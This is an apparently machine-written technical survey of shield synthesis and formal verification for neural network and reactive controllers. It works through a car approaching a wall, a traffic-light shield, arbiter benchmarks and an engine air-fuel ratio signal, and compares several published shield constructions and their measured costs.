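# Shield Synthesis and Verification for Neural Network Controllers

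## Neural network controllers, safety properties and safety games

A neural network controller is a trained network that steers a physical system, such as a car, a drone or an engine, which control engineers call the plant. It reads the plant's observed state, such as a car's speed and its distance from the next obstacle, and returns a control action, such as a braking command. Controller and plant form a closed loop, because each action changes the state on which the next action depends. Many of these networks are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The method suits tasks that are hard to program but easy to score. However, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that it gives no formal guarantee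 about the finished controller.

Two families of methods, shielding and verification, can provide safety guarantees for neural network controllers. A shield is a component, computed from a formal specification, that checks the controller's actions at run time and blocks or corrects the unsafe ones. The first shields, from 2015, guarded conventional digital systems. Verification proves before deployment that the controller or the whole closed loop stays safe. Both need a precise definition of "safe" and a way to find the states from which the system can still be kept safe.

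### Why testing falls short

A test run shows what the controller does from one starting state under one sequence of events. If a controller has ten sensor inputs and a tester rounds each to 100 levels, there are 10^20 combinations. A simulator that checked a million of them per second would need about three million years, and it would still miss the values between levels.

Random testing instead gives a statistical bound. If 1,000 independent test drives pass without a crash, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the crash probability is below roughly 0.3 per cent per drive, or 3,000 crashes per million drives, provided that later drives resemble the tests.

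The closed loop makes the problem worse because the effects of mistakes appear late. Kresse and colleagues describe a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. The car has not hit anything yet, but no action can now prevent a collision because the mistake was made several steps earlier. A test that checks only the next state would have approved that earlier action.

### Safety and liveness

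*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. An execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of permitted executions. A system has the property if all its executions are in the set.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a set of executions P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite prefix, its first i states, with no continuation in P. For example, "the drone never touches a building" is a safety property because the states up to and including a collision are enough to show a violation, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it.

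A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning α has a continuation β such that αβ lies in P. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is an example. No finite recording can refute it, because the drone might still arrive later.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "the drone reaches its destination without touching a building", avoiding buildings is the safety property and reaching the destination is the liveness property. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, typically a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

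Adding a deadline turns a requirement that something eventually happen into a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses the example of access to a shared resource. "Nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is, because exceeding the maximum is a bad thing that can be identified when it happens.

The guarantees in the literature on neural network controllers fall into five kinds:

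| Kind of property | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The car never touches the wall | Safety |
| Bounded response | The controller answers every braking request within five steps | Safety |
| Safety over a finite horizon | The car does not touch the wall during the first 50 steps | Safety |
| Bound on the probability of failure | The drone hits a building within 20 steps with probability at most 5 per cent | Neither: it concerns all executions together |
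| Stability | A pendulum that starts nearly upright stays nearly upright and settles at the upright position | Safety and liveness combined |

Adding a counter to the state reduces bounded response to an invariant. The counter starts when a request arrives, rises by one at each step and resets when the answer comes. A state in which the request is still open after five steps, for example, then becomes another unsafe state to avoid.

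Kresse and colleagues give a definition of finite-horizon safety that most closed-loop proofs follow in some form. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach and possibly others that it cannot. A controller is certified safe to horizon H if this set contains no unsafe state during the first H control steps. The certificate extends to all time if the states computed at some step all lie within those of the previous step, because later steps can then add no new states. A certified controller is safe in the modelled plant, but a safe controller can fail certification if the over-approximation includes unsafe states that the closed loop cannot reach.

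When no controller can rule out failure, the usual fallback is to bound its probability. Much of the reinforcement learning literature instead limits expected cost. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that such a limit still permits rare catastrophic failures in individual runs, and they require a failure probability of exactly zero. Stability proofs usually rely on a certificate, a function of the state that establishes stability for all time if it meets certain conditions.

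### Enforcement at run time and verification before deployment

A run-time monitor observes one execution as it happens. Schneider analyses monitors that stop a system when its next step would violate a policy, and he shows that they can enforce only safety properties. This is because a monitor must reject a bad execution after finitely many steps, without knowing the future, and finitely many steps can never show that a liveness property has been violated. Replacing the offending step with an acceptable one, instead of stopping the system, does not materially change his result.

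Verification works on a description of the system and covers all its possible executions at once. In the closed-loop case, the verifier pushes a whole set of states through the controller and the plant's equations of motion, step after step, and checks for overlap with the unsafe states. Verification can in principle establish liveness as well as safety, but its result holds for one network and no longer applies after retraining. A shield does not depend on the network's weights, so the same shield can guard a controller that changes every day. However, the shield has to run alongside the controller and may interfere with it.

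Schneider's monitors can rely on the operating system to terminate a program just before a forbidden step, but a moving car keeps rolling when its software stops. A shield for a physical plant must therefore intervene while a safe action still exists, which requires working out in advance which states leave a way to stay safe. A shield combines the two approaches, with an analysis of all possible futures before deployment and a quick check at run time.

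### The safety game and its backward algorithm

The analysis treats the controller and its environment as players in a game. In each state, the controller picks an action. The environment then picks one of the results that the model allows for that action, such as a gust of wind, a slippery road or another driver's move. The controller wins if play never enters a state marked unsafe. Otherwise, the environment wins. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does.

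When the number of states is finite, a backward search finds this region. The algorithm starts with a losing set that contains only the unsafe states. It then adds every state in which each available action has at least one possible result in the losing set, because the environment can force the play into that set from there. The algorithm repeats this step until it finds no new states to add. The remaining states form the winning region.

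To avoid re-examining the whole graph in each round, the search can store the number of good actions that remain for each state. When a state joins the losing set, the algorithm follows its incoming edges backwards, removes the actions that have just become bad and lowers the counts. A state whose count reaches zero also joins the losing set. The algorithm processes each edge only once, so its running time is linear in the size of the game graph, O(|V| + |E|) for |V| states and |E| edges. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) states this bound for safety games, and *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the matching bound for the backward search, O(m) for m edges.

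Solving a safety game takes time linear in the size of its graph, but the graph can be very large because each variable in the model multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. Six variables with 100 values each give a trillion states.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes a simple way to turn a winning region into a shield for games in which the controller sees the full state. For each state, the shield stores a list of every action that belongs to some winning strategy. At run time, it allows a proposed action if it is on the list and otherwise substitutes one that is. Such a shield is maximally permissive, meaning it forbids an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. It also needs no memory, because the current state determines the list.

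### A car and a wall

A small example can be solved by hand. A car is d cells from a wall and moves at speed v, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, keeping it between 0 and 3, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. The car crashes if d falls to 0 or below.

The first round of the backward search finds states in which every action leads immediately to a crash. Braking is the most cautious action, so checking it is enough. At speed 2 the car brakes to 1 and moves one cell, so it crashes if d = 1. At speed 3 it brakes to 2 and moves two cells, so it crashes if d = 1 or d = 2. At speeds 0 and 1 the car can stand still, so no state with d ≥ 1 is lost.

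The second round adds one state, d = 3 at speed 3. Braking there leads to d = 1 at speed 2, which the first round marked as lost, and holding the speed leads into the wall. The third round adds no states. At d = 4 and speed 3, for example, braking leads to d = 2 at speed 2, from which the car can brake again and then stop with one cell to spare.

| Speed v | Cells covered under full braking | Lost distances, apart from the crash itself | Smallest winning distance |
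|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 (round 1) | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 (round 1), 3 (round 2) | 4 |

The winning region in the table is the set of states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 + 1. Under full braking from speed v, the car covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, and it must have at least one cell left when it stops.

Suppose the car is at d = 4 with v = 2 and a neural network proposes an action. Braking takes the car to d = 3 at speed 1, where the required distance is 1. Holding speed takes it to d = 2 at speed 2, where the required distance is 2. The shield allows both actions. Accelerating takes the car to d = 1 at speed 3. A check of the next state alone would allow this, because the car has not crashed, but the shield blocks it because the required distance at speed 3 is 4.

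So far the environment has had no choices. Suppose the road is slippery, and whenever the car moves the environment may push it one extra cell. The same search now gives smallest winning distances of 1, 1, 3 and 6 for the four speeds. At d = 4 and v = 2, holding the speed can leave the car at d = 1, still at speed 2, so the shield must block that action too, leaving only braking. The shield blocks it even if the extra slide almost never happens, because the game considers every possible environment move, however unlikely. This makes the guarantee absolute, but it also causes much of the caution that engineers criticise in shields.

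### Why the winning region is the largest invariant set

An invariant set is a set of states that the closed-loop system never leaves once it is inside. A controller can keep a set invariant if every state in it has an action that can lead only to states in the set. If the set also contains no unsafe states, the controller can keep the system safe forever from any state in it.

The winning region is such a set because every state in it has at least one action whose possible results all stay inside. If a state had no such action, every action could lead to the losing set, and the algorithm would have added the state to that set.

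The winning region contains every safe set that a controller can keep invariant. Let S be any such set. The losing set initially contains only unsafe states, so it contains no state in S. Suppose it still contains no state in S after some number of rounds. Each state in S has an action whose results all stay in S, and hence outside the losing set, so the next round adds no state in S. When the search ends, the losing set therefore contains no state in S, so S lies within the winning region.

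In the car example, the states with speed 0 or 1 and d of at least 1 also form an invariant set. A shield built on that set would be safe but would never let the car exceed one cell per step. The largest invariant set is preferable in practice because, as Oh and colleagues note, an overly restrictive one can keep a learning controller from doing its task well.

Control theorists arrived at the same set under other names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains the states that currently violate no constraint, from the viability kernel, its largest subset that some control law can keep invariant. In the car example, the state d = 1 at speed 3 is in the constraint set but not in the viability kernel. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) identifies the maximal controlled invariant set with the winning set of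 a game between the control input and the disturbance. For continuous motion, the staircase of minimum distances in the car example becomes the braking parabola in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

An exact answer is no longer guaranteed when states are continuous. *GenSys* (2021) adapts the search to infinite state spaces by starting from all the safe states and shrinking the set. After i rounds, the set contains the states from which the controller can stay safe for at least i steps. If the loop stops, the result is the exact winning region, but it may never stop. Kresse and colleagues recall that the exact computation is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. This means that no algorithm can solve every case. Methods for real plants therefore mostly use a smaller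 invariant set, a finite horizon or a coarser model.

### What a formal guarantee depends on

The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that many specifications guarantee some conditions on the assumption that others hold. For a shield or a verified controller, the assumptions concern the model, the specification and the observed state. The car example shows how each assumption can fail.

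In the model, braking always lowers the speed by 1, so the car is in the winning region at d = 2 and v = 2. If the brakes do not grip for a single step, the car moves two cells and hits the wall, even though the winning region was computed correctly. The same workshop report warns that operating outside the known assumptions can invalidate verification results, and an autonomous system is likely to meet such conditions during its working life.

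The specification mentions only a wall. If a pedestrian stands two cells in front of it, the shield will let the car drive through that cell, because the specification does not define doing so as unsafe. Requirements such as avoiding pedestrians are easy to add once someone has thought of them, but no one can tell from the proof that one is missing.

Errors in the observed state are perhaps the most troublesome for neural network controllers, since the distance often comes from a camera and a second network. Suppose the car is at d = 3 with v = 2 and the sensor reports d = 4. The shield looks up the wrong entry and allows the car to hold its speed. The car arrives at d = 1, still at speed 2, and can no longer avoid the wall. Delay has a similar effect. At a steady speed of 2, a reading that is one step old shows four cells when only two remain. A designer who knows the largest possible error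 can have the shield approve an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the reading. If the error is at most one cell, the shield then allows only braking when the reading is d = 4 at speed 2.

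## A traffic light controller: shields for reactive systems

The first shields guarded digital circuits, and the standard example is a traffic light controller. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) considers a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller is a reactive system, which runs indefinitely, reading an input and returning an output at every time step. The input p is 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches and 0 otherwise. The output gives the color of the highway light and then the farm road light, so gr means green for the highway and red for the farm road.

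A real controller may also coordinate with other crossings, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust to the time of day. That can make it too complex to verify. Bloem and colleagues leave it as it is and attach a small circuit that enforces three properties:

1. The output gg never occurs.
2. When p = 1, the output is rr.
3. The lights never change from gr to rg, or back, without passing through rr.

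### A truth table and an automaton

The first two properties concern a single moment, so a truth table is enough to enforce them.

| p | Controller's output | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rr | rr |
| 0 | rg | rg |
| 0 | gr | gr |
| 0 | gg | gr |
| 1 | any | rr |

The shield changes only outputs that break a rule. When the controller outputs gg and there is no emergency vehicle, any of the other three outputs would satisfy the rules, and this table uses gr. If h is 1 when the highway light is green and f is 1 when the farm road light is green, the corrected lights are h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f. The circuit needs three logic gates and no memory.

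Property 3 depends on the previous lights, so the shield needs memory. Bloem and colleagues express all three properties as a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads each input and output and enters an error state as soon as they violate a property. In state H, the highway has green; in F, the farm road has green; and in B, both have red.

| Current state | Next state after gr (p = 0) | Next state after rg (p = 0) | Next state after rr (any p) |
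|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | error | B |
| F | error | F | B |
| B | H | F | B |

The output gg leads to the error state from everywhere, and so does any output other than rr when p = 1.

### After two green lights

Suppose the automaton is in state F and the controller outputs gg with p = 0. The shield can replace this with rg or rr. Choosing the state from which to continue monitoring is harder, because the shield cannot observe the controller's internal memory. The right state is F if the correct output would have been rg, and B if it would have been rr. The choice matters at the next step, because gr is legal from B but not from F.

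The shield therefore tracks both states. If the controller outputs gr next, with p still 0, only B is consistent with a single mistake, so the shield drops F and moves to H. If the controller instead outputs rg with p = 1, neither state allows it and the shield registers a second violation. The only legal output in that case is rr, which leads to B from both states, so only B remains. Bloem and colleagues call this approach "innocent until proved guilty". A shield that had settled on F would have treated the legal gr as another error and overridden it.

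The choice of correction also affects what happens next. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), in *Shield synthesis*, compare two shields at a crossing without the emergency input:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield A | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Shield B | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

Shield A gives the second road green at step 2. The lights cannot go straight from rg to gr, so shield A has to override the controller again at step 3. Shield B turns both lights red and matches the controller one step later. Both shields are safe, but shield B interferes less.

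### Correctness and minimum interference

Bloem and colleagues require a shield to satisfy correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the shield and the design (their term for the guarded system) together always satisfy the critical properties, even if the design alone violates them. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only when a violation has become unavoidable, and then as little as possible.

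Correctness alone would be easy to achieve. A circuit that outputs rr forever satisfies all three traffic light properties, but it never lets cars cross. Minimum interference rules out such a circuit and protects useful behaviour that isn't in the specification, such as short waiting times.

The formal definition uses two distances. One measures how far the shield's output sequence departs from the design's, and the other measures how severely the design violates the specification. The first must never exceed the second. If the design makes no mistake, the second distance is zero, so the shield must copy every output unchanged.

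"Unavoidable" refers to the worst case over future inputs. In one of the paper's examples, an output that differs from the current input leads to a state where whether an error follows depends only on the next input. The shield must prevent entry into that state even though it is not yet an error, as in the car example.

A shield must ensure correctness for every possible design, so the synthesis algorithm takes only the properties as input. Engineers can therefore shield a purchased component without its source code, and a certifier can check the shield without checking the component. The shield also stays valid when engineers change the component.

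The shield must also respond within the same time step. Schneider's monitors halt a program before a violation, and *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Rollet and colleagues) describes enforcers that buffer or suppress events. Those methods suit a stream of messages, but traffic lights must show a signal at every moment, and the shield has to choose it without seeing the next input. *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against STL* (Su, 2025) applies the same restriction to computer-controlled physical systems, where an enforcer may neither delay a reaction nor shut the system down.

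### Five steps to a k-stabilizing shield

To make "as little as possible" precise, Bloem and colleagues introduce k-stabilizing shields. After a violation, such a shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps, counting the step of the violation itself. The construction has five steps:

1. **Violation monitor.** The algorithm computes the winning region of the safety automaton with the usual backward search. It then builds a monitor that tracks every state the design might be in. A counter jumps to k when the design leaves the winning region and falls by one at each later step.
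2. **Validity monitor.** Engineers may already have proved some properties of the design. This monitor records whether those still hold. If they fail, the shield may do anything, which leaves the algorithm more freedom to find a small circuit.
3. **Deviation monitor.** A two-state machine records whether the shield's last output differed from the design's.
4. **Safety game.** The algorithm combines the three monitors with the automaton for all the properties. At each step the environment picks the input and the design's output, and the shield picks the final output. The shield loses if its output breaks a property or if it deviates while the counter is at zero.
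5. **Solution.** A winning strategy, written as a circuit, is the shield. If none exists, the algorithm raises k by one and tries again, starting from k = 1.

The construction assumes that violations are rare. If a second one occurs while the counter is above 1, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode. It still enforces the properties, but matching the design is no longer a goal. A 1-stabilizing shield never enters this mode because its counter never exceeds 1.

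Some specifications have no k-stabilizing shield for any k. Suppose a design with two output bits must either output 10 forever or keep the first bit at 0 forever, and it starts with 11. The shield must commit to one pattern. The design can then follow the other, and the shield must override it forever because of a single mistake. The five-step algorithm would raise k forever. Bloem and colleagues therefore add a variant based on a Büchi game, in which the shield must reach the end of recovery infinitely often. It can decide whether any finite k works.

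### What the shields did in tests

For the traffic light, the tool produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. After optimisation the circuit had 5 latches, which store one bit each, and 41 gates. Most of its states were unreachable or redundant, so three states are enough to describe its whole behaviour.

The researchers attached the shield to a textbook controller in which they had planted two bugs. The first bug made the controller switch from rg straight to gr if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment. The second made it turn only the highway light red when an emergency vehicle came.

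| Step | p | States tracked before the step | Controller | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | F | rg | rg |
| 7 | 0 | F | gr | rr |
| 8 | 0 | F or B | gr | gr |
| 12 | 1 | B | rg | rr |

The shield caught both bugs and deviated for one step each time.

A second test used an arbiter for the ARM AMBA bus, a circuit that decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection. One property forbids any new access during a locked burst of four transfers, and the shield for it had 4 latches and 77 gates. A planted bug made the arbiter miscount and start the next burst too early. The shield blocked that start, but the arbiter behaved as if the burst were under way and started nothing else until it would have ended. The bus lost several steps of useful work even though the shield had changed only one signal at one step, because minimum interference limits changes to the output but not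 their later effects inside the design.

Larger sets of arbiter properties took longer. Synthesis produced a shield in 0.1 to 242 seconds for six of the nine sets and exceeded the one-hour limit for the other three. The researchers also tried ten common patterns from temporal logic, a language for statements such as "p holds until q" and "eventually p", and gave the liveness patterns deadlines to turn them into safety properties. The pattern "p occurs within 256 steps" needed an automaton with 259 states, but synthesis took only 33 seconds and the shield had 134 gates. Another pattern, which requires p to come before r within 16 steps of q, needed only 18 states, but synthesis took 377 seconds and the shield had 13,140 gates.

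### Uncertain recovery and bursts of errors

Könighofer and colleagues address specifications for which no k works. Their admissible shield guarantees the shortest possible recovery wherever a finite one exists. Where none exists, it picks the correction that would end the deviation soonest if the design's later outputs were favorable. The critical properties hold in both cases, but in the second the deviation may last forever. Könighofer and colleagues obtained admissible shields for the three arbiter sets that had timed out in 2015.

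In *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error*, Wu, Zeng and Wang (2016) object to the fail-safe mode. In their example, a design makes two mistakes in a row and then behaves correctly. The 2015 shield enters fail-safe mode at the second mistake and outputs 01 from then on, whatever the design does. An arbiter shield in this mode could keep the bus safe by refusing every request.

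Their own shield copies the design again as soon as the burst ends. After every violation, its monitor adds a state that stands for all the legal states the design could be in. Bloem and colleagues had already suggested resetting the counter instead of entering fail-safe mode, but they kept the assumption of rare errors because it makes a k-stabilizing shield more likely to exist.

Tolerating bursts can make a shield much larger. For the pattern "p before r" with a bound of 12, the specification has 14 states. The k-stabilizing shield has 753 states and took 6.3 seconds to synthesize, while the burst-error shield has 27,338 states and took 1,414.5 seconds. On other benchmarks the burst-error method was faster, partly because it first solves two smaller games and uses their winning regions as a starting point for the full game.

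| Arbiter properties | States in specification | Output signals | k-stabilizing shield, 2015 | Admissible shield with fail-safe mode, 2017 | Burst-error shield, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.1 s | same as k-stabilizing | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 s | same as k-stabilizing | 2.2 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 65 s | same as k-stabilizing | 97.6 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 242 s | same as k-stabilizing | 61.8 s |
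| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | over 1 hour | 45 s | 472.9 s |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 6 | over 1 hour | 98 s | not reported |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 6 | over 1 hour | 432 s | not reported |

The published results conflict on whether properties 1, 2, 4 and 5 together have a k-stabilizing shield. Könighofer and colleagues state that none exists. Wu and colleagues report one with 101 states, which the 2015 algorithm took 3,992.9 seconds to find, a few minutes past the original time limit. Unless the two groups encoded the properties differently, one of these results must be wrong.

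### Deadlines and clocks

The shields so far measure time in discrete steps and use Boolean signals. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Shield Synthesis for Real* that real-valued signals need other methods. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) build shields for continuous-time requirements, such as "a light that goes on stays on for between 1 and 5 time units", in *It's Time to Play Safe*. They build these shields from timed automata, which are automata with clocks.

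When timing matters, a system can also violate a requirement by doing nothing. The shield may therefore act in the system's place at the last moment before further delay would leave the winning region. It cannot detect whether the system was about to act by itself, so a small amount of unnecessary interference is inevitable.

Recovery is also harder, since the shield must work out the values of the system's hidden clocks. The method uses fault models, each describing one possible error, such as a clock that wrongly resets to zero. The shield hands back control when all the fault models that still fit the observations agree on the system's state. The method assumes a single, temporary fault that one of the models covers. Covering every possible fault of a given kind can take exponentially many models. If the system never resets a clock, the shield may never recover from an error in that clock.

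Bloem, Jensen and colleagues tested timed shields without the recovery guarantee on a simulated line of cars, where a learned controller drove the followers. Without a shield, ten-car lines crashed in 983 simulations and four-car lines in 13. The paper gives the number of simulations as 1,000 in one place and 10,000 in another, but only 1,000 fits its average times before a crash. The shield prevented all crashes. It raised the average reward from 170 to 608 for ten cars but lowered it from 1,070 to 685 for four, where the unshielded controller had gained reward by taking risks that rarely led to a crash.

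### Shields beyond safety properties

Admissible, burst-error and timed shields enforce only safety properties. Könighofer and colleagues explain that minimum interference is incompatible with enforcing liveness. Minimum interference lets a shield intervene only when a violation has become unavoidable, and a liveness violation never becomes unavoidable at any point in a run. Schneider's monitors have the same limitation.

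A shield can even break a liveness property that the design satisfies. In their example, an arbiter answers each request by granting two resources at once, although the safety property allows only one. The unshielded arbiter grants both resources infinitely often, but the shield removes the grant for the first resource every time, so that resource is never available.

Their liveness-preserving shield avoids this outcome. Engineers list the liveness properties that matter, and the synthesis game then requires that recovery end infinitely often and that the shielded output satisfy all the listed properties if the design does. The shield cannot add liveness to a design that lacks it. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to ω-regular properties, a class of conditions on infinite runs that includes both safety and liveness.

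Cost-based shields have a different objective. *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers through Quantitative Games* (Avni et al., 2019) attaches a cost to intervention, so that a shield can weigh it against other goals. A related paper, *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), again uses traffic lights. Its model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. The shield minimises a weighted long-run average of two costs, one for poor traffic performance and one for intervening. If traffic from one direction becomes unusually dense, the shield may override a legal light to shorten the total waiting time.

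A long-run average is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of traffic determines its value. Cost-based shields are useful for performance, but they have the same weakness as limits on expected cost, so engineers who need gg never to occur must still enforce that as a separate, absolute rule.

### Do shields scale where full synthesis does not?

Bloem and colleagues argue that shield synthesis can succeed where reactive synthesis fails. Reactive synthesis generates the entire controller from a complete specification. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that this takes time doubly exponential in the length of the temporal logic formula in the worst case. A formula of length n can require an automaton with about 2^n states, and making that automaton deterministic, so that it can be used in a game, can add a second exponential. For n = 3, 2^(2^n) is 256, and for n = 6 it is about 18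 quintillion.

The time needed to synthesize a shield grows quickly with the specification, though it does not depend on the size of the design. If no property has already been proved, the running time is O(k² · 2^(2|R|) · |R|²), where |R| is the number of states in the combined automaton. The exponential factor arises because the algorithm tracks sets of possible states, and |R| states have 2^|R| subsets. Each added property also multiplies |R| by the number of states in its own automaton.

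This bound assumes a finished automaton, whereas the bound for reactive synthesis starts from a formula. Engineers who begin with a formula must first build the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in size, and tracking sets of its states can then add a third exponential. In the worst case, shield synthesis is therefore no easier than full synthesis. Its advantage is that engineers can leave out most of the specification. Three traffic light rules give an automaton with three safe states, while a complete specification would also need to cover sensors, buttons and timing.

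The benchmarks support this more limited claim. Synthesis mostly finished quickly for sets of up to three arbiter properties, but it ran for more than an hour on some sets of three or four with only 12 to 23 states. The 259-state automaton took 33 seconds, so the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Könighofer and colleagues explain that some errors leave many possible states to track and others only a few. None of these experiments compares a shield with full synthesis of the same controller, so they do not show how large the practical advantage is.

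Whether synthesis is exponential also depends on where the shield sits. The circuits above are post-shields, which correct an output after the design produces it and must then infer the design's hidden state. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a pre-shield for human drone operators, which lists the safe actions before the operator chooses one. Because the pre-shield always observes which action the operator picked, it can follow the original automaton without tracking sets of states. Synthesis then requires only the winning region, which the backward search finds in linear time. However, the operator or controller must choose from the list, so a pre-shield cannot guard a finished component that does not use such a list.

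## An engine controller: shields for real-valued signals

The traffic light shield picks from four combinations of lights, but an engine controller works with numbers that can take any value in a range. In *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019), Wu and colleagues extend shields to such signals, with a car's powertrain as their main case. The signal they shield is the relative error of the air-fuel ratio, μ = (λ − λ_ref)/λ_ref, where λ is the actual ratio and λ_ref the reference value. If μ = 0.1, the ratio is 10 per cent too high. Two of the rules, in simplified form, are:

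1. In power mode, |μ| < 0.2.
2. After a switch from power mode to normal mode, |μ| < 0.02 until power mode returns.

### A correction that no number satisfies

A Boolean shield receives only the truth values of |μ| < 0.2 and |μ| < 0.02, not the value of μ. Suppose the engine has just left power mode and μ = 0.3. Both statements are false, but rule 2 requires the second to be true. Rule 1 does not apply in normal mode, and the shield changes as little as possible, so it makes the second statement true and leaves the first false. No output can satisfy both values, because its error would have to be at least 0.2 and also below 0.02.

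Conflicts can also involve several signals. Any two of the constraints x + y ≤ 1.53, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 can be satisfied together, but all three cannot.

Wu and colleagues remove the impossible combinations during synthesis. They reject the alternative of forbidding each one when the shield produces it and then trying again, because the shield must respond within the same time step and the number of attempts is hard to bound in advance.

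### The relaxation and feasibility automata

The method first solves the ordinary Boolean safety game. It then combines the winning region with two automata and solves the game again.

The feasibility automaton restricts the shield by entering an "infeasible" state when the shield's output combines truth values that no real number satisfies, such as |μ| < 0.02 being true and |μ| < 0.2 being false. The shield loses if the automaton reaches that state, so it has to find another correction. In the example, it must make both statements true.

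The relaxation automaton restricts the environment. It enters an "impossible" state when the shield receives an input that could never occur, either because the truth values contradict each other or because they break a physical law. For instance, a clock that has passed a deadline cannot later be before it. The shield does not have to handle such inputs, so these states count as safe. Without this second automaton, the shield could lose the game because of inputs that never occur.

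To find the conflicts, the tool splits the statements into groups that share no variables with each other. It then tests combinations within each group with a linear-programming solver, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. When a combination has no solution, the solver isolates a minimal conflicting subset, and the tool rules out every other combination that contains that subset.

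Engineers can add their own assumptions about the plant or the controller to the relaxation automaton. This makes a shield easier to find, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions. If an input that they rule out does occur, the shield may output anything.

### Predict first, solve if necessary

At run time, the shield converts the real-valued signals into truth values and runs the Boolean shield. If the Boolean shield changes nothing, the original numbers pass through. Otherwise, the shield has to find a number that fits the corrected truth values.

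Many values may satisfy the constraints. In power mode, for example, both 0 and −0.19 satisfy |μ| < 0.2, but a signal that jumps between them could disturb the components that use it. The shield therefore predicts the next value from recent ones by regression and checks whether the prediction satisfies the constraints. If it does not, the solver looks for the permitted value closest to the average of the last N values.

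Suppose the last three outputs in power mode were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and the controller now proposes 0.35. A linear prediction gives 0.16, which is within bounds, so the shield outputs it. If the last three outputs were instead 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19, the prediction is 0.21, which breaks rule 1. With N = 3, the solver then returns the average of those three outputs, 0.17.

### Results on seven applications

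Wu and colleagues tested 13 sets of rules from seven applications on a desktop-class processor. The table gives the full rule set for each application.

| Application | Rules | Synthesis time | States in shield | Correction by prediction | Correction by solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powertrain | 5 | 1.15 s | 158 | 0.25 ms | 0.28 ms |
| Autonomous driving | 2 | 0.80 s | 164 | 0.32 ms | 0.20 ms |
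| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 0.55 s | 48 | 0.29 ms | 0.29 ms |
| Drone control | 2 | 0.08 s | 7 | 0.30 ms | 0.31 ms |
| General control | 3 | 0.52 s | 118 | 0.30 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 0.10 s | 6 | 0.23 ms | 0.31 ms |
| Water tank | 2 | 0.10 s | 10 | 0.30 ms | 0.22 ms |

Synthesis took between 0.08 and 1.15 seconds for all 13 sets. Every correction took less than 0.5 milliseconds, and the shield needed less than a microsecond when the output was already correct. These are measured times, so they do not prove a worst-case limit.

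Prediction saved less time than its design suggests. It had a longer reported time than solving in four of the 13 sets, although Wu and colleagues describe it as significantly faster. Both steps use the same solver, which may explain why the times are so close.

### When a bounded signal protects the plant

Wu and colleagues connected the five-rule shield to a simulation of the powertrain, and the corrected μ stayed within its limits in every mode. However, they state that the shield does not correct the flawed design, which they say includes the plant's overshoot. The shield only protects other components that use μ from the faulty values.

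This distinction matters because μ only describes the mixture in the engine, so changing μ does not change the mixture. Suppose the air-fuel ratio is 30 per cent too high and the shield changes the signal to 19 per cent. A component that cannot handle values above 20 per cent is then safe. But an alarm that should sound at 25 per cent does not sound, so the correction could make the engine less safe.

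A shield has more influence on the plant when the signal is a command. For example, one water tank rule closes the inflow and opens the outflow for three time units when the level exceeds 93. If the valves work, the shield controls the flow, but determining whether the tank can overflow also requires a model of the tank, which can be as simple as its capacity and maximum fill rate. If the tank holds 100 units and gains at most 2 per step, the level can reach at most 95 before the inflow closes, so the rule is sufficient. If it can gain 10 units per step, it may overflow before the rule takes effect.

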